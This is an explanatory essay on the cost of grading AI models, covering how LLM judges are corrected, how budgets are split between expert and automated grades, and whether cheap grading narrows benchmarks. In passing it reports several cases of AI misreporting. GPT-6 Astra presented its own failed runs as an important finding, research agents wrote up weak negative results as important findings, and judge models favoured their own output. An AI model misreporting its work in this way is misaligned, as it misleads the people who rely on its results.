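The ceiling exists because the tester has to learn the judge's error rates from expert grades. If the tester already knew exactly how often the judge passes good and bad answers, cheap grades could replace any number of expert ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the gain over expert grades alone would then be about

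1 + (N/n) × ρ²

With 100 expert grades and 10,000 from the judge that agrees 66% of the time, the gain is about 11, compared with 1.11 before.

However, a small mistake about the judge's error rates can cause a larger error in the corrected score. Suppose the tester believes that the judge passes 66% of good memos and 34% of bad ones, but it actually passes 37% of the bad memos from a new model. If half of that model's memos are good, the judge passes 51.5% of them. The tester's correction gives (51.5 − 34)/(66 − 34), or 54.7%, instead of the true 50%. The three-point mistake about the judge produces an error of almost five points in the score, and collecting more grades from the judge will not reduce it.

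Error rates can differ between models by much more than three points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested one judge on answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge passed correct answers 38 percentage points more often than incorrect ones for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 points more often for Gemma 3 12B. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence.

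Shen and colleagues therefore assume only that the judge's error rates lie within certain limits, which they estimate from expert grades of the tested model's own answers. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates three unknowns: the model's failure rate, the share of bad answers that the judge catches and the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. It finds the values that make all the observed grades most probable while keeping the judge's two rates within their limits. When there are few expert grades, the limits prevent a handful of unusual answers from producing an implausible estimate of the judge's errors.

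With these limits, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, so the factor-of-two theorem does not apply to it. Narrow limits reduce the variance but may exclude the true error rates, while wide ones add little information. On a set of toxic comments and a set of potentially unsafe chatbot responses, the method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more expert grades. Setting separate limits for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to having about 43% more expert grades. The largest improvements came when there were the fewest expert grades.

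## How should a fixed budget be split between expert and automated grades?

A tester with $10,000 for grading legal memos could pay lawyers $100 per memo to grade 100 of them. The tester could instead have lawyers grade fewer memos and an LLM judge grade thousands, then use prediction-powered inference to correct the judge's average. The best split depends on the two prices and on how often the judge's grades differ from the lawyers'. When the judge is far cheaper, lawyers often need to grade only a few percent of the memos, but they still receive nearly all of the money.

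### The best share of items for experts

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, looked for the most accurate unbiased score that a budget B can buy. The judge grades every item at a cost of c_g each, and experts also grade a random share p of the items at a cost of c_h each. For T items, the total cost and the variance of the corrected score are

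B = T × (c_g + p × c_h)

variance = (Var − MSE + MSE/p) / T

Var is the variance of the experts' grades across items. MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's grade and the expert's grade on the same item. With pass-or-fail grades, MSE is the share of items on which the two disagree.

A larger p makes each item more expensive, so the budget covers fewer items. A smaller p leaves fewer expert grades for measuring the judge's errors. The best compromise is

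p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE/(Var − MSE)]

This formula applies only if MSE is below Var × c_h/(c_h + c_g). Otherwise, the tester should drop the judge and have experts grade every item. When experts cost far more than the judge, the condition is roughly that MSE is below Var.

Suppose half the memos are good, so Var is 0.25, and the judge disagrees with lawyers on 15% of memos. If a lawyer's grade costs $100 and the judge's costs $0.10, lawyers should grade √(0.001 × 0.15/0.10) of the memos, or about 3.9%. For this share and several others, the table lists the cost of a score with a typical error of five points.

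| Share of memos that lawyers grade | Memos needed | Lawyers' grades, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,040 | 60.4 | $6,640 |
| 2% | 3,040 | 60.8 | $6,380 |
| 3.9% | 1,589 | 61.5 | $6,310 |
| 10% | 640 | 64.0 | $6,460 |
| 25% | 280 | 70.0 | $7,030 |
| 100%, without the judge | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |

The best share reduces the budget by about 37%, and lawyers still receive more than 97% of the money. Any share from 2% to 10% keeps the cost within 3% of the minimum, so a rough estimate of the judge's error rate is good enough for planning.

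Making this judge cheaper would help little, because it would save only 40% even if it were free. Making it more accurate would help much more. A judge that disagreed with lawyers on 10% of memos would save 50% even at $1 per grade, ten times the price of this one.

A judge that disagrees with experts on 34% of items, about as often as GDPval's automated grader does, fails the condition because 0.34 is more than 0.25, so the rule is to use experts alone. The rule is slightly too strict because it gives the judge's grades full weight. With the best weight, (1 − ρ²) × Var replaces MSE in the formulas, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades. The judge with 34% disagreement then saves about 8%, and the one with 15% disagreement saves about 46%.

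The condition is harder to meet when models do well. If 90% of memos are good, Var is 0.09, and even a judge that disagrees with lawyers on only 10% of memos doesn't meet the condition.

The tester should also add the price of a run to c_g. PaperBench's prices are about $400 for a run, $66 for an automated grade and $1,200 for an expert's. At those prices, reaching a given precision using a judge with the same 15% disagreement would cost about 2% more than using experts alone. Even with the best weight, the judge would save less than 1%.

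### Sending hard items to experts

A random sample wastes some expert time on items that the judge almost always grades correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore derived a second rule, which makes an item's chance of going to an expert proportional to √u, where u is the expected squared difference between the expert's and the judge's grades for that item. Every item with u above a threshold goes to an expert.

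Sending a larger share of hard items than easy ones to experts would bias an ordinary average of the corrections, so the tester divides each correction by the item's chance of going to an expert. For example, a lawyer's correction to an easy memo with a 1.4% chance counts for about 71 easy memos, and a correction to a hard memo with a 5.3% chance counts for about 19 hard ones.

Those chances are best if the judge disagrees with lawyers on 2% of one half of the memos and 28% of the other half. The average disagreement is still 15%, but the saving rises from 37% to 52%. If every memo were equally hard, the second rule would be the same as the first.

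To use this rule, the tester has to predict which items the judge is likely to get wrong before paying an expert to grade them. One way is to use the judge's own confidence. If the judge gives a memo a probability g of being good, and its probabilities are accurate, then u is g(1 − g). The tester also needs Var, MSE and the cut-off above which every item goes to an expert. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated these either from earlier tests of other models or from 200 items that the expensive grader had graded.

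Wrong estimates of difficulty can make the score much less precise, but they do not bias it as long as every item has some chance of going to an expert. If the judge's confidence in the example were high on exactly the wrong half of the memos, the tester would send easy memos to lawyers at the rate meant for hard ones. The same precision would then cost about 41% more than using lawyers alone.

The largest reported savings came from a test without human graders. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's on questions from Chatbot Arena. Their expensive grader was the majority verdict of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and their cheap grader was Gemma-3 4B, a small model they had trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. Using settings taken from comparisons of other models, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader alone would have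 required for a typical error of five points.

Sending a fixed share of items at random did nearly as well, so choosing the hard items contributed little to that result. The researchers then kept only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's confidence. Choosing hard items helped much more on this artificial set, although the total cost was still about 50% of the baseline.

Three other datasets with human labels contained answers to questions with supporting documents, summaries in several languages, and photographs. Combining human and automated grades improved precision on all three, but choosing hard items for human grading was hardly better than choosing items at random. On the summaries, the gains were small even when the method used perfect information about the automated grader's errors, because that grader was poor. For most testers, the sensible default is therefore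 to have humans grade a fixed share of items, chosen at random.

### The square-root rule in Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving, of 14-fold. They also divide the variance of a score into two parts. One part, σ²_eval/n, comes from having only n items with cheap grades. The other, σ²_cal/m, comes from having only m expensive grades with which to calibrate the judge. The best ratio is

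m/n = √(c_g/c_h) × √(σ²_cal/σ²_eval)

This is the same rule as before if σ²_cal is MSE and σ²_eval is Var − MSE. The tester can also use it to check a test in progress, since the expensive grades' share of the budget should equal the calibration's share of the variance. If calibration causes 90% of the variance but expensive grades take only 50% of the money, the tester should buy more of them.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5, not a human, as the expensive grader. The cheap grader, GPT-4.1-nano, cost about a sixteenth as much. Both used a scale of 0 to 100 to score five systems' answers to about 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four of the systems were versions of Llama 3.3 70B with different random seeds or instructions, including one instructed to mislead the user. The fifth was the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

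Landesberg and Narayan used a sample of answers graded by both GPT-5 and a cheap judge to learn how to predict GPT-5's score from the cheap judge's score and the answer's length. They then averaged the predicted scores for each system. For the cost comparison, GPT-5 graded only 250 answers, 5% of those from one system, and they used the same calibration for all five systems.

| | GPT-5 grades every answer | Judge with calibration |
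|---|---|---|
| Cost of GPT-5's grades | $55.00 | $0.55 |
| Cost of the judge's grades | None | $3.50 |
| Total | $55.00 | $4.05 |
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 100% | 99% |

The 14-fold saving corresponds to the 99% accuracy in the table. The paper also reports 94% accuracy, but this is an average over experiments in which GPT-5 graded 5% to 100% of 500 to 5,000 prompts. The saving falls to 3.5-fold when GPT-5 grades 25% of the prompts.

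The $4.05 does not include the cost of checking that the calibration works for each system. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using 50 to 200 expensive grades per system for the check. For the other four systems, that would add $0.44 to $1.76 and reduce the saving to between 9-fold and 12-fold. The check is necessary because the calibrated judge scored the misleading system about 31 points too high. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 6.5 percentage points even after calibration.

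### Why a 14-fold saving is compatible with the factor-of-two limit

According to the factor-of-two theorem, a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert grades needed. The theorem compares two ways of reaching the same precision, whereas Landesberg and Narayan's 14-fold figure compares their method with GPT-5 grading all 25,000 answers, which may be far more than the ranking required. Having GPT-5 grade a random 5% of each system's answers, without a judge, would cost $2.75, a 20-fold saving. The judge should therefore be compared with a small sample like that.

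In their worked example, with 1,000 prompts and 50 GPT-5 grades, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, so σ²_cal is 0.45 times σ²_eval. If the two add up to the variance of GPT-5's own scores, as they should with a good calibration, GPT-5 alone would need 145 grades for the same precision. By this rough estimate, that would cost only about 1.3 times as much as the 50 GPT-5 grades and 1,000 cheap ones. Under the square-root rule, GPT-5 would grade about 17% of the prompts instead of 5%, and using GPT-5 alone would then cost about 1.7 times as much for the same precision.

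Sharing one calibration between models can save much more. If the 50 GPT-5 grades were used for all five systems, the advantage would rise from 1.3 to about 2.0, or to about 4.7 with the best split. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only methods that stay unbiased without assuming the judge makes the same errors on every model. That assumption can fail badly, as it does for the misleading system.

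Ranking these systems was also easier than measuring their quality. Four of the ten pairs included the misleading system, which was much worse than the rest. Without calibration, the cheap judge ordered 91% of pairs correctly on average, but none of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true score. Calibration raised the average to 94%, and intervals that accounted for uncertainty in the calibration contained the true score about 95% of the time.

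A model can often predict another model's grades better than a human's. This also helps explain the 60% saving on Chatbot Arena, where the cheap grader had learned from the expensive grader's verdicts. A tester whose expensive grader is a panel of lawyers should not expect the same saving without testing the cheap grader against lawyers.

### Choosing among several cheap graders

Testers can often choose between several judges at different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget problem to this case. Its method calculates how many items each judge, or combination of judges, should grade and how much weight each set of grades should get. This requires the variance of each grader's scores and the correlations between graders' scores, which the tester estimates from items that all the graders have graded.

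Sometimes the best plan is a cascade, in which a better judge corrects a cheaper one and experts correct the better judge. Suppose the cheaper judge passes 70% of several thousand memos. On a sample of 500, the better judge's pass rate is five points lower. On 60 memos, the lawyers' pass rate is two points lower than the better judge's. Applying both corrections in full gives a final score of 63%.

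Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested the method with 250 items that already had reference grades, so they spent the budget only on more automated grades. On Chatbot Arena, they had human preferences and two automated judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash alone worked best on a small budget, and using both worked best on a large one. Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts correlated with people's no more closely than Flash's did.

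In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions for errors and had to give a verdict after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Short reasoning was the best value on a small budget because the money covered more solutions. As the budget grew, longer reasoning became worthwhile because the resulting verdicts correlated better with the correct ones. Longer reasoning did not generally make the judge less biased, so the correction was still necessary.

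In three experiments, the new method gave more precise estimates at every budget than using any single judge or always using all the judges together. However, it has to estimate many correlations from a few expert grades, which can make its confidence intervals too narrow. This happened to a slight degree in one experiment with 250 reference grades and a large budget, but not with 1,000 reference grades.

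### Escalating to humans in stages

Some tests are run only to make a decision, such as whether a model is reliable enough to release, so a tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for choosing between two possible pass rates at the lowest expected cost while limiting the chance of a wrong decision in either direction.

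The tester obtains a fixed set of answers in advance. For each one, SCALE can use the judge alone, use a human alone, or use the judge first and then decide whether to pay for a human check. After each grade, it updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the grades so far are under one pass rate than under the other. It stops when the ratio is high or low enough, and uses a fallback test if the answers run out first.

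Suppose a tester wants to know whether 80% or 90% of a model's memos are good. Each memo that a lawyer passes multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 90% by 1.125 (0.9/0.8), and each memo the lawyer fails halves it (0.1/0.2). In the classical version of such a test, with a 5% limit on each kind of error, the tester stops when one pass rate is about 19 times as well supported as the other.

Now suppose the judge passes 90% of good memos and 30% of bad ones. A memo it passes is very likely to be good whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, so a lawyer's check adds little. A memo it fails has a 56% chance of being good if the true pass rate is 90%, but a 36% chance if it is 80%. By Ham and colleagues' measure of information, checking a failed memo provides four to six times as much evidence as checking a passed one.

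In a numerical example that varied the price of human review, SCALE cost up to 36% less than using only humans or only the judge, whichever was cheaper. With stricter limits on wrong decisions, the saving reached 39%. Savings were largest when human review was moderately priced. SCALE used humans almost exclusively when they were cheap and relied on the judge when they were very expensive.

The method can rely on the judge alone only because it assumes that the judge's error rates are known. Ham and colleagues also give a version that estimates these rates from a pilot and allows for the pilot's sampling error. The pilot must still use answers from the model being tested, because a judge's error rates differ between models. The method also treats every human grade as correct, so it suits work on which experts rarely disagree.

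### A procedure for a tester

These methods can be combined into a procedure that begins with a small pilot:

1. Work out the cost of one expert grade and of one extra item, including the run, the automated grade and any new task.
2. Finish the judge's instructions using items that will not count towards the score.
3. Choose 50 to 200 items at random from the new model's answers, and have the experts and every candidate judge grade all of them.
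4. Calculate Var, and each judge's MSE and correlation with the experts. Use experts alone if no judge would save a worthwhile amount.
5. Use the formula to find the share of items for experts, and send them a random sample of that size. Favour hard items only if the judge's confidence clearly predicted its errors in the pilot, and give every item a reasonable chance of selection.
6. Correct the judge's average, and compare the experts' share of the budget with their share of the variance before spending the last of the money.

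Suppose a tester has $10,000, a lawyer's grade costs $100, and each extra memo costs $1 to produce and grade automatically. In a pilot of 60 memos, the lawyers pass 30 and the judge disagrees with them on 9. Var is about 0.25 and MSE is 0.15, so lawyers should grade about 12% of the memos. The budget covers about 755 memos, of which lawyers grade about 92. The pilot can supply 60 of those grades, so the tester needs about 32 more. The score's typical error is 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 if the tester spends the whole budget on lawyers.

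The formula assumes that the tester can always get more items. If there are only 200 tasks and the model attempts each once, the judge should grade all 200 and lawyers should grade about 98, which gives a typical error of about 4.5 points. Writing hundreds of new tasks at GDPval's $398 each would cost far more than it could save on lawyers' grades.

The size of the pilot also depends on the precision required. On a pass-or-fail test, 200 expert grades alone give a typical error of at most 3.5 percentage points. A tester who accepts a five-point error should therefore run a smaller pilot or take the settings from earlier tests.

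For a new model, the tester can reuse the planned share but should check the old correction before reusing it. With 15% disagreement, 50 new expert grades measure the judge's bias with a typical error of about 5.5 points, and 200 reduce that error to about 2.7 points. A check of this size can catch a judge that is badly wrong about the new model, but it can't establish which of two models is better when their scores are only two or three points apart.

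## Does the price of grading decide which capabilities are tested?

The price of grading may affect what a tester chooses to test, before there is any budget to split. Short answers and computer code cost very little to grade, while a business report can take a specialist an hour and a research paper can take days. A tester with a fixed budget can therefore publish many more scores for short answers and code. AI companies then train their models to do well on the tests that exist. If testers and companies behave this way, published scores mostly measure abilities that are cheap to grade.

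Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make a version of this argument in *We tried to automate Epoch*, saying that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and give this as one reason why models' scores have grown faster than AI's effect on the economy. Their other two reasons are that many tests compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and that companies sometimes train a model for a particular test.

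If the price of grading decides which capabilities are tested, we would expect the most widely used tests to have no human graders and to miss faults that human graders notice. We would also expect testers to move into new fields once grading there becomes cheap.

### The make-up of a leading index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranks models using its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which the firm was using in November 2026, as a weighted average of nine tests.

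| Test | What the model does | How the test produces grades | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows in simulated business apps | A program inspects the final state of the apps | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software and system administration jobs | A program runs tests | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Does computing work from scientific research | A program runs tests | 15% |
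| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves physics problems | An official server checks numbers, formulas and Python functions | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers factual questions | An LLM judge compares answers with known ones | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | An LLM judge compares answers with known ones | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | An LLM judge applies a rubric | 5% |
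| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | A program runs tests and an LLM judge applies a rubric | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Does tasks from multi-week business projects | LLM judges apply a rubric and compare pairs of answers | 15% |

Programs or LLM judges grade every test in the index. Programs alone grade 40% of the index by weight, and LLM judges grade another 25% by matching short answers to known ones. The remaining 35% is more open-ended work, which LLM judges grade using rubrics or pairwise comparisons.

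Experts could grade that 35%, but it would be expensive. Each model produces 500 answers about documents, 396 code changes and 91 pieces of business work. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and spent an hour on each, grading one model would cost $98,700, and the firm would pay this again for every model it added.

This makes human grading unattractive, but it doesn't prove that price determined the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis lists four principles for its testing: identical conditions for every model, no unfair penalties for answers that follow the instructions, prompts without worked examples, and published methods. Low cost is not among them. Automated graders would help keep conditions identical even if experts worked for free.

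Grading cost alone does not determine the index's choice of tests or graders. Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest to grade, because a program only has to find the letter the model chose, but none of the nine tests uses them. Artificial Analysis runs two multiple-choice tests, one in 16 languages and one with images, but reports them separately. It also pays for more expensive judges where it thinks they are necessary, though evidently only automated ones. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the short factual answers, while the panel that applies AA-Briefcase's rubrics includes Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort.

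### How the grader shapes the test

The choice of grader can change what a test measures even after the tester has chosen the field. In GDPval, the clearest example, experts graded all 220 published tasks, but the automated grader cannot grade 12 of them, such as those involving music. These 12 are a small share of the total, but they are unevenly spread across occupations. Each occupation has only five tasks, so losing two would remove 40% of its sample.

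Patwardhan and colleagues write that they released the automated grader as a cheaper proxy because the assessment is expensive to run with industry experts. They still recommend grading by experts and don't consider the proxy a full substitute. In this case, the price of expert grading led directly to a version of the test that covers less.

Better judges have since removed some of these limits. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on all 220 tasks. Its LLM judges read documents as both text and images. It sends any comparison with audio or video files to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process them directly, so tasks with sound don't have to be left out. Those grades may be less accurate than the others, because a model that can process a sound file may still judge music poorly.

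PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version of PaperBench, keeps the same tasks but drops part of the work. Its judge only reads the agent's code, so an agent can receive full marks for code that has never run. Scores on the two versions are weakly correlated, so a tester who switches to the cheaper one is measuring the ability to write plausible research code rather than the ability to replicate a result.

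Some choices are less visible because the task stays the same. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about documents that average 46 pages. The judge receives the question, the answer and one rubric criterion at a time, but not the document. It can check whether the answer contains the figure that the criterion requires, but it can't detect an invented figure elsewhere in the answer unless a criterion covers it. Each model's 500 answers require 6,375 verdicts, so including the whole document every time would add a lot of text and cost. Artificial Analysis does not give cost as the reason, and the simpler explanation may be that a judge doesn't need the document to apply a precise criterion.

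A programmatic check also limits a task because a program must be able to inspect the result. AutomationBench-AA tests sales, support and human resources work in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program can confirm that an agent sent a message to the right customer and did not delete any records, but it would be much harder to check automatically whether the message would calm an angry customer.

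### What people notice when they grade the same work

The best way to check whether cheap grading misses something is to have people grade work that a machine has already graded. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source software. An agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a program runs the project's tests to see whether the patch works. In real projects, maintainers also decide whether to merge the patch (make it part of the software).

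METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had previously been merged. METR therefore also reported the models' results relative to that 68%. The table gives approximate averages across the five models, calculated from METR's figures.

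| Standard | Share of AI attempts that meet it |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the automated tests | 56% |
| A maintainer would merge the patch | 21% |
| The same merge rate, relative to the 68% for human patches | Just over 30% |

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as they rejected the human ones. To check whether the tests were also failing good patches, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. They found valid patches for only one problem. The automated grader's errors therefore almost all favoured the models.

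The reasons for rejection show what the tests had missed. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the software. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of problems (61 and 63), so a buyer who looked only at the test results would have missed METR's finding that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

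METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally have. The models are now more than a year old.

It is uncertain whether the gap was growing. The models' merge rate rose more slowly than their test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

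METR's comparison is unusually informative because it changed only the grader and kept the same tasks and patches. The Center for AI Safety's trial of an LLM judge on freelance projects was similar. In both cases the cheap grader scored the work too high, which made the models look much closer to replacing professionals than they were.

### Epoch's office work

Epoch AI changed both the tasks and the grader. In its October 2026 study, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

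Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean either model completed 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A programmatic check that looked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion could have passed this work.

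Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met its standard. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so using them as judges would have been a poor way to save staff time.

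The choice of tasks, rather than the grading method, may explain why expert grading showed a 17-point difference that automated grading did not. Fable 5.2 might be better at the kinds of work that Epoch does, and an accurate automated grader might have found the same gap on the same tasks. In October, hand grading and the index had largely agreed. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's tasks, and both were at or near the top of the index.

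The number of tasks is also small. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a typical error of about nine points. A gap of 17 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive. Epoch could reduce the error by adding tasks, but its staff would have to grade each one, and Hong and colleagues already describe the method as more work than most standard benchmarks.

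### Research papers and laboratory work

Some kinds of work still have no cheap grader that testers know to be reliable. One is open-ended research, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent the main research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and its own computing budget. The agent could not find the papers' answers online. The researchers who wrote each paper, after months of work on the same question, then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

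The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed computing faults and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing experiments, and written up the negative results as important findings. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. An assessment that scored only the engineering would have made these agents look much better.

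Kirgis and colleagues say that grading limited the size of their study. The reviews needed experts on the exact question and took days, so the team could study only two papers. They also list 15 earlier evaluations and experiments in AI research. In 12 of these, programs or LLM judges score the work, usually because the task is to improve a number such as training speed. The list is a selection, so it doesn't establish the proportion in the whole field.

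In this study, the supply of qualified people was probably more of a limit than money. Only a handful of people have spent months on a particular unpublished question, and higher fees would not increase their number. If an author spent two full days on a review at $100 an hour, the review would cost $1,600. Each agent used between a third and two-fifths of its $3,000 budget, or about $1,000 to $1,200, before the cost of computing for experiments, so the review would cost only a little more than the run.

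Other teams have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers are also experts and cost the tester nothing. Kirgis and colleagues explain that the resulting grades are weak evidence, because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

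An LLM judge might have reached the right verdict on both of the agents' papers. One AI reviewer that the agents consulted rejected their drafts every time and raised many of the same objections as the authors, though another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. But a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right both times, so two bad papers can't show whether an AI reviewer recognises good research. Testing that would also require good papers, and experts to identify them.

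The authors' grades may be biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But both verdicts were so far below the threshold for acceptance that a moderate bias would not have changed them.

Another expensive measurement is the randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which involved 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This result does not rule out a modest effect, and newer models may help more.

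A written test could not have answered the same question. An LLM judge can grade a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure, but a beginner also has to handle the equipment properly and notice when something has gone wrong. Most of the cost of such a trial probably comes from the participants, supervision and laboratory rather than the grading, so it would cost far more than a set of biology questions even if grading were free.

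### Law, medicine and long documents

Cheap grading has also let testers cover more capabilities. A few years ago, professionals had to read every answer in a test of legal drafting or medical advice. Artificial Analysis now routinely runs such tests with LLM judges. Harvey LAB-AA, which it developed with the legal AI company Harvey, contains 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Models write memos, summarise depositions and mark up contracts. Each task has a rubric of 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, and three LLM judges assess every criterion, producing roughly 20,000 verdicts per model.

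In medicine, the firm runs HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the rubrics in advance, and HealthBench Professional, for which each model writes 2,100 replies. GDP.pdf's 100 tasks draw on 4,592 pages of professional documents. AA-Briefcase goes further by having judges decide which of two pieces of business work has the deeper analysis and which looks more professional. None of these tests would exist in their current form if testers covered only what a simple program could check.

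LLM judges were already cheap in 2023, but they were not good enough to apply a detailed legal rubric. The price of an adequate grade fell once they were, which helped tests cover more capabilities. This wider coverage also depended on experts to write the rubrics.

Software shows how this can happen within months. In March 2026, METR needed maintainers to find out which patches were fit to merge. In June, the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, which tries to build the maintainers' standard into an automated test. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours each building the tasks. They wrote rubrics that cover problems such as regressions, where a change breaks code that used to work. At $100 an hour, their time would be worth at least $80,000. The second version of FrontierCode now makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis' index,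 and GPT-6 Luna applies the rubric.

FrontierCode grades much more of what maintainers care about than SWE-bench Verified does. But it cannot fully replace a maintainer, because a rubric covers only the faults its author expected. Comparing the judge's verdicts with new decisions by maintainers, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified, would show how much this matters.

The legal test has a similar limit. Artificial Analysis added a check for invented claims after Harvey's studies of human preferences found that lawyers cared a lot about them. One LLM flags statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second LLM tries to refute each flag. A task scores zero if a serious flag is not refuted. But the check does not cover statutes or court decisions. For the bakery memo, it would catch a misquotation of the landlord's reply, but if the memo based an argument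 on an overruled case, only a rubric criterion written for that case could catch the error.

Across these fields, automated grading spreads first to work whose requirements experts can specify in advance. A lawyer, for example, can list the issues that a memo must raise. The task in Kirgis and colleagues' study was to find something new, so no one could have listed every acceptable discovery beforehand.

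### Other reasons for narrow tests

Testers would still leave out a great deal if expert grading were free. GDPval used expert graders but still excluded manual work and tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people. It also required each request to contain all the necessary information, although working out what a client wants is a large part of many jobs.

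Writing tasks is expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that building GDPval involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars. Its 1,320 tasks take a professional about seven hours each. At $42 an hour, that time is worth roughly $390,000 in total, not counting recruitment or the average of five reviews per task. Difficulty also affects which tasks testers use. In another test of office work that Epoch AI describes, the designers used LLMs to make the professionals' tasks harder, and it is unclear how much less typical of real work this made them.

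Testers also discard tasks that models have mastered. The version of CritPt in the index omits 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in every attempt. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its office study once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing these tasks keeps a test useful for ranking new models, but makes its score a poorer measure of ability across the whole field.

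Others narrow their tests because they care more about some fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, present 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because they expect the best models to have the most effect elsewhere. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy.

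Human grades can be hard to reproduce, which gives testers a reason to avoid human graders at any price. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had once accepted, and a new group of maintainers might judge the same patches differently. A program gives the same patch the same verdict every time. LLM judges are less consistent than programs, but a tester can keep the model and instructions fixed. Artificial Analysis has the same judge assess a given AA-Briefcase criterion for every model so that the results stay comparable.

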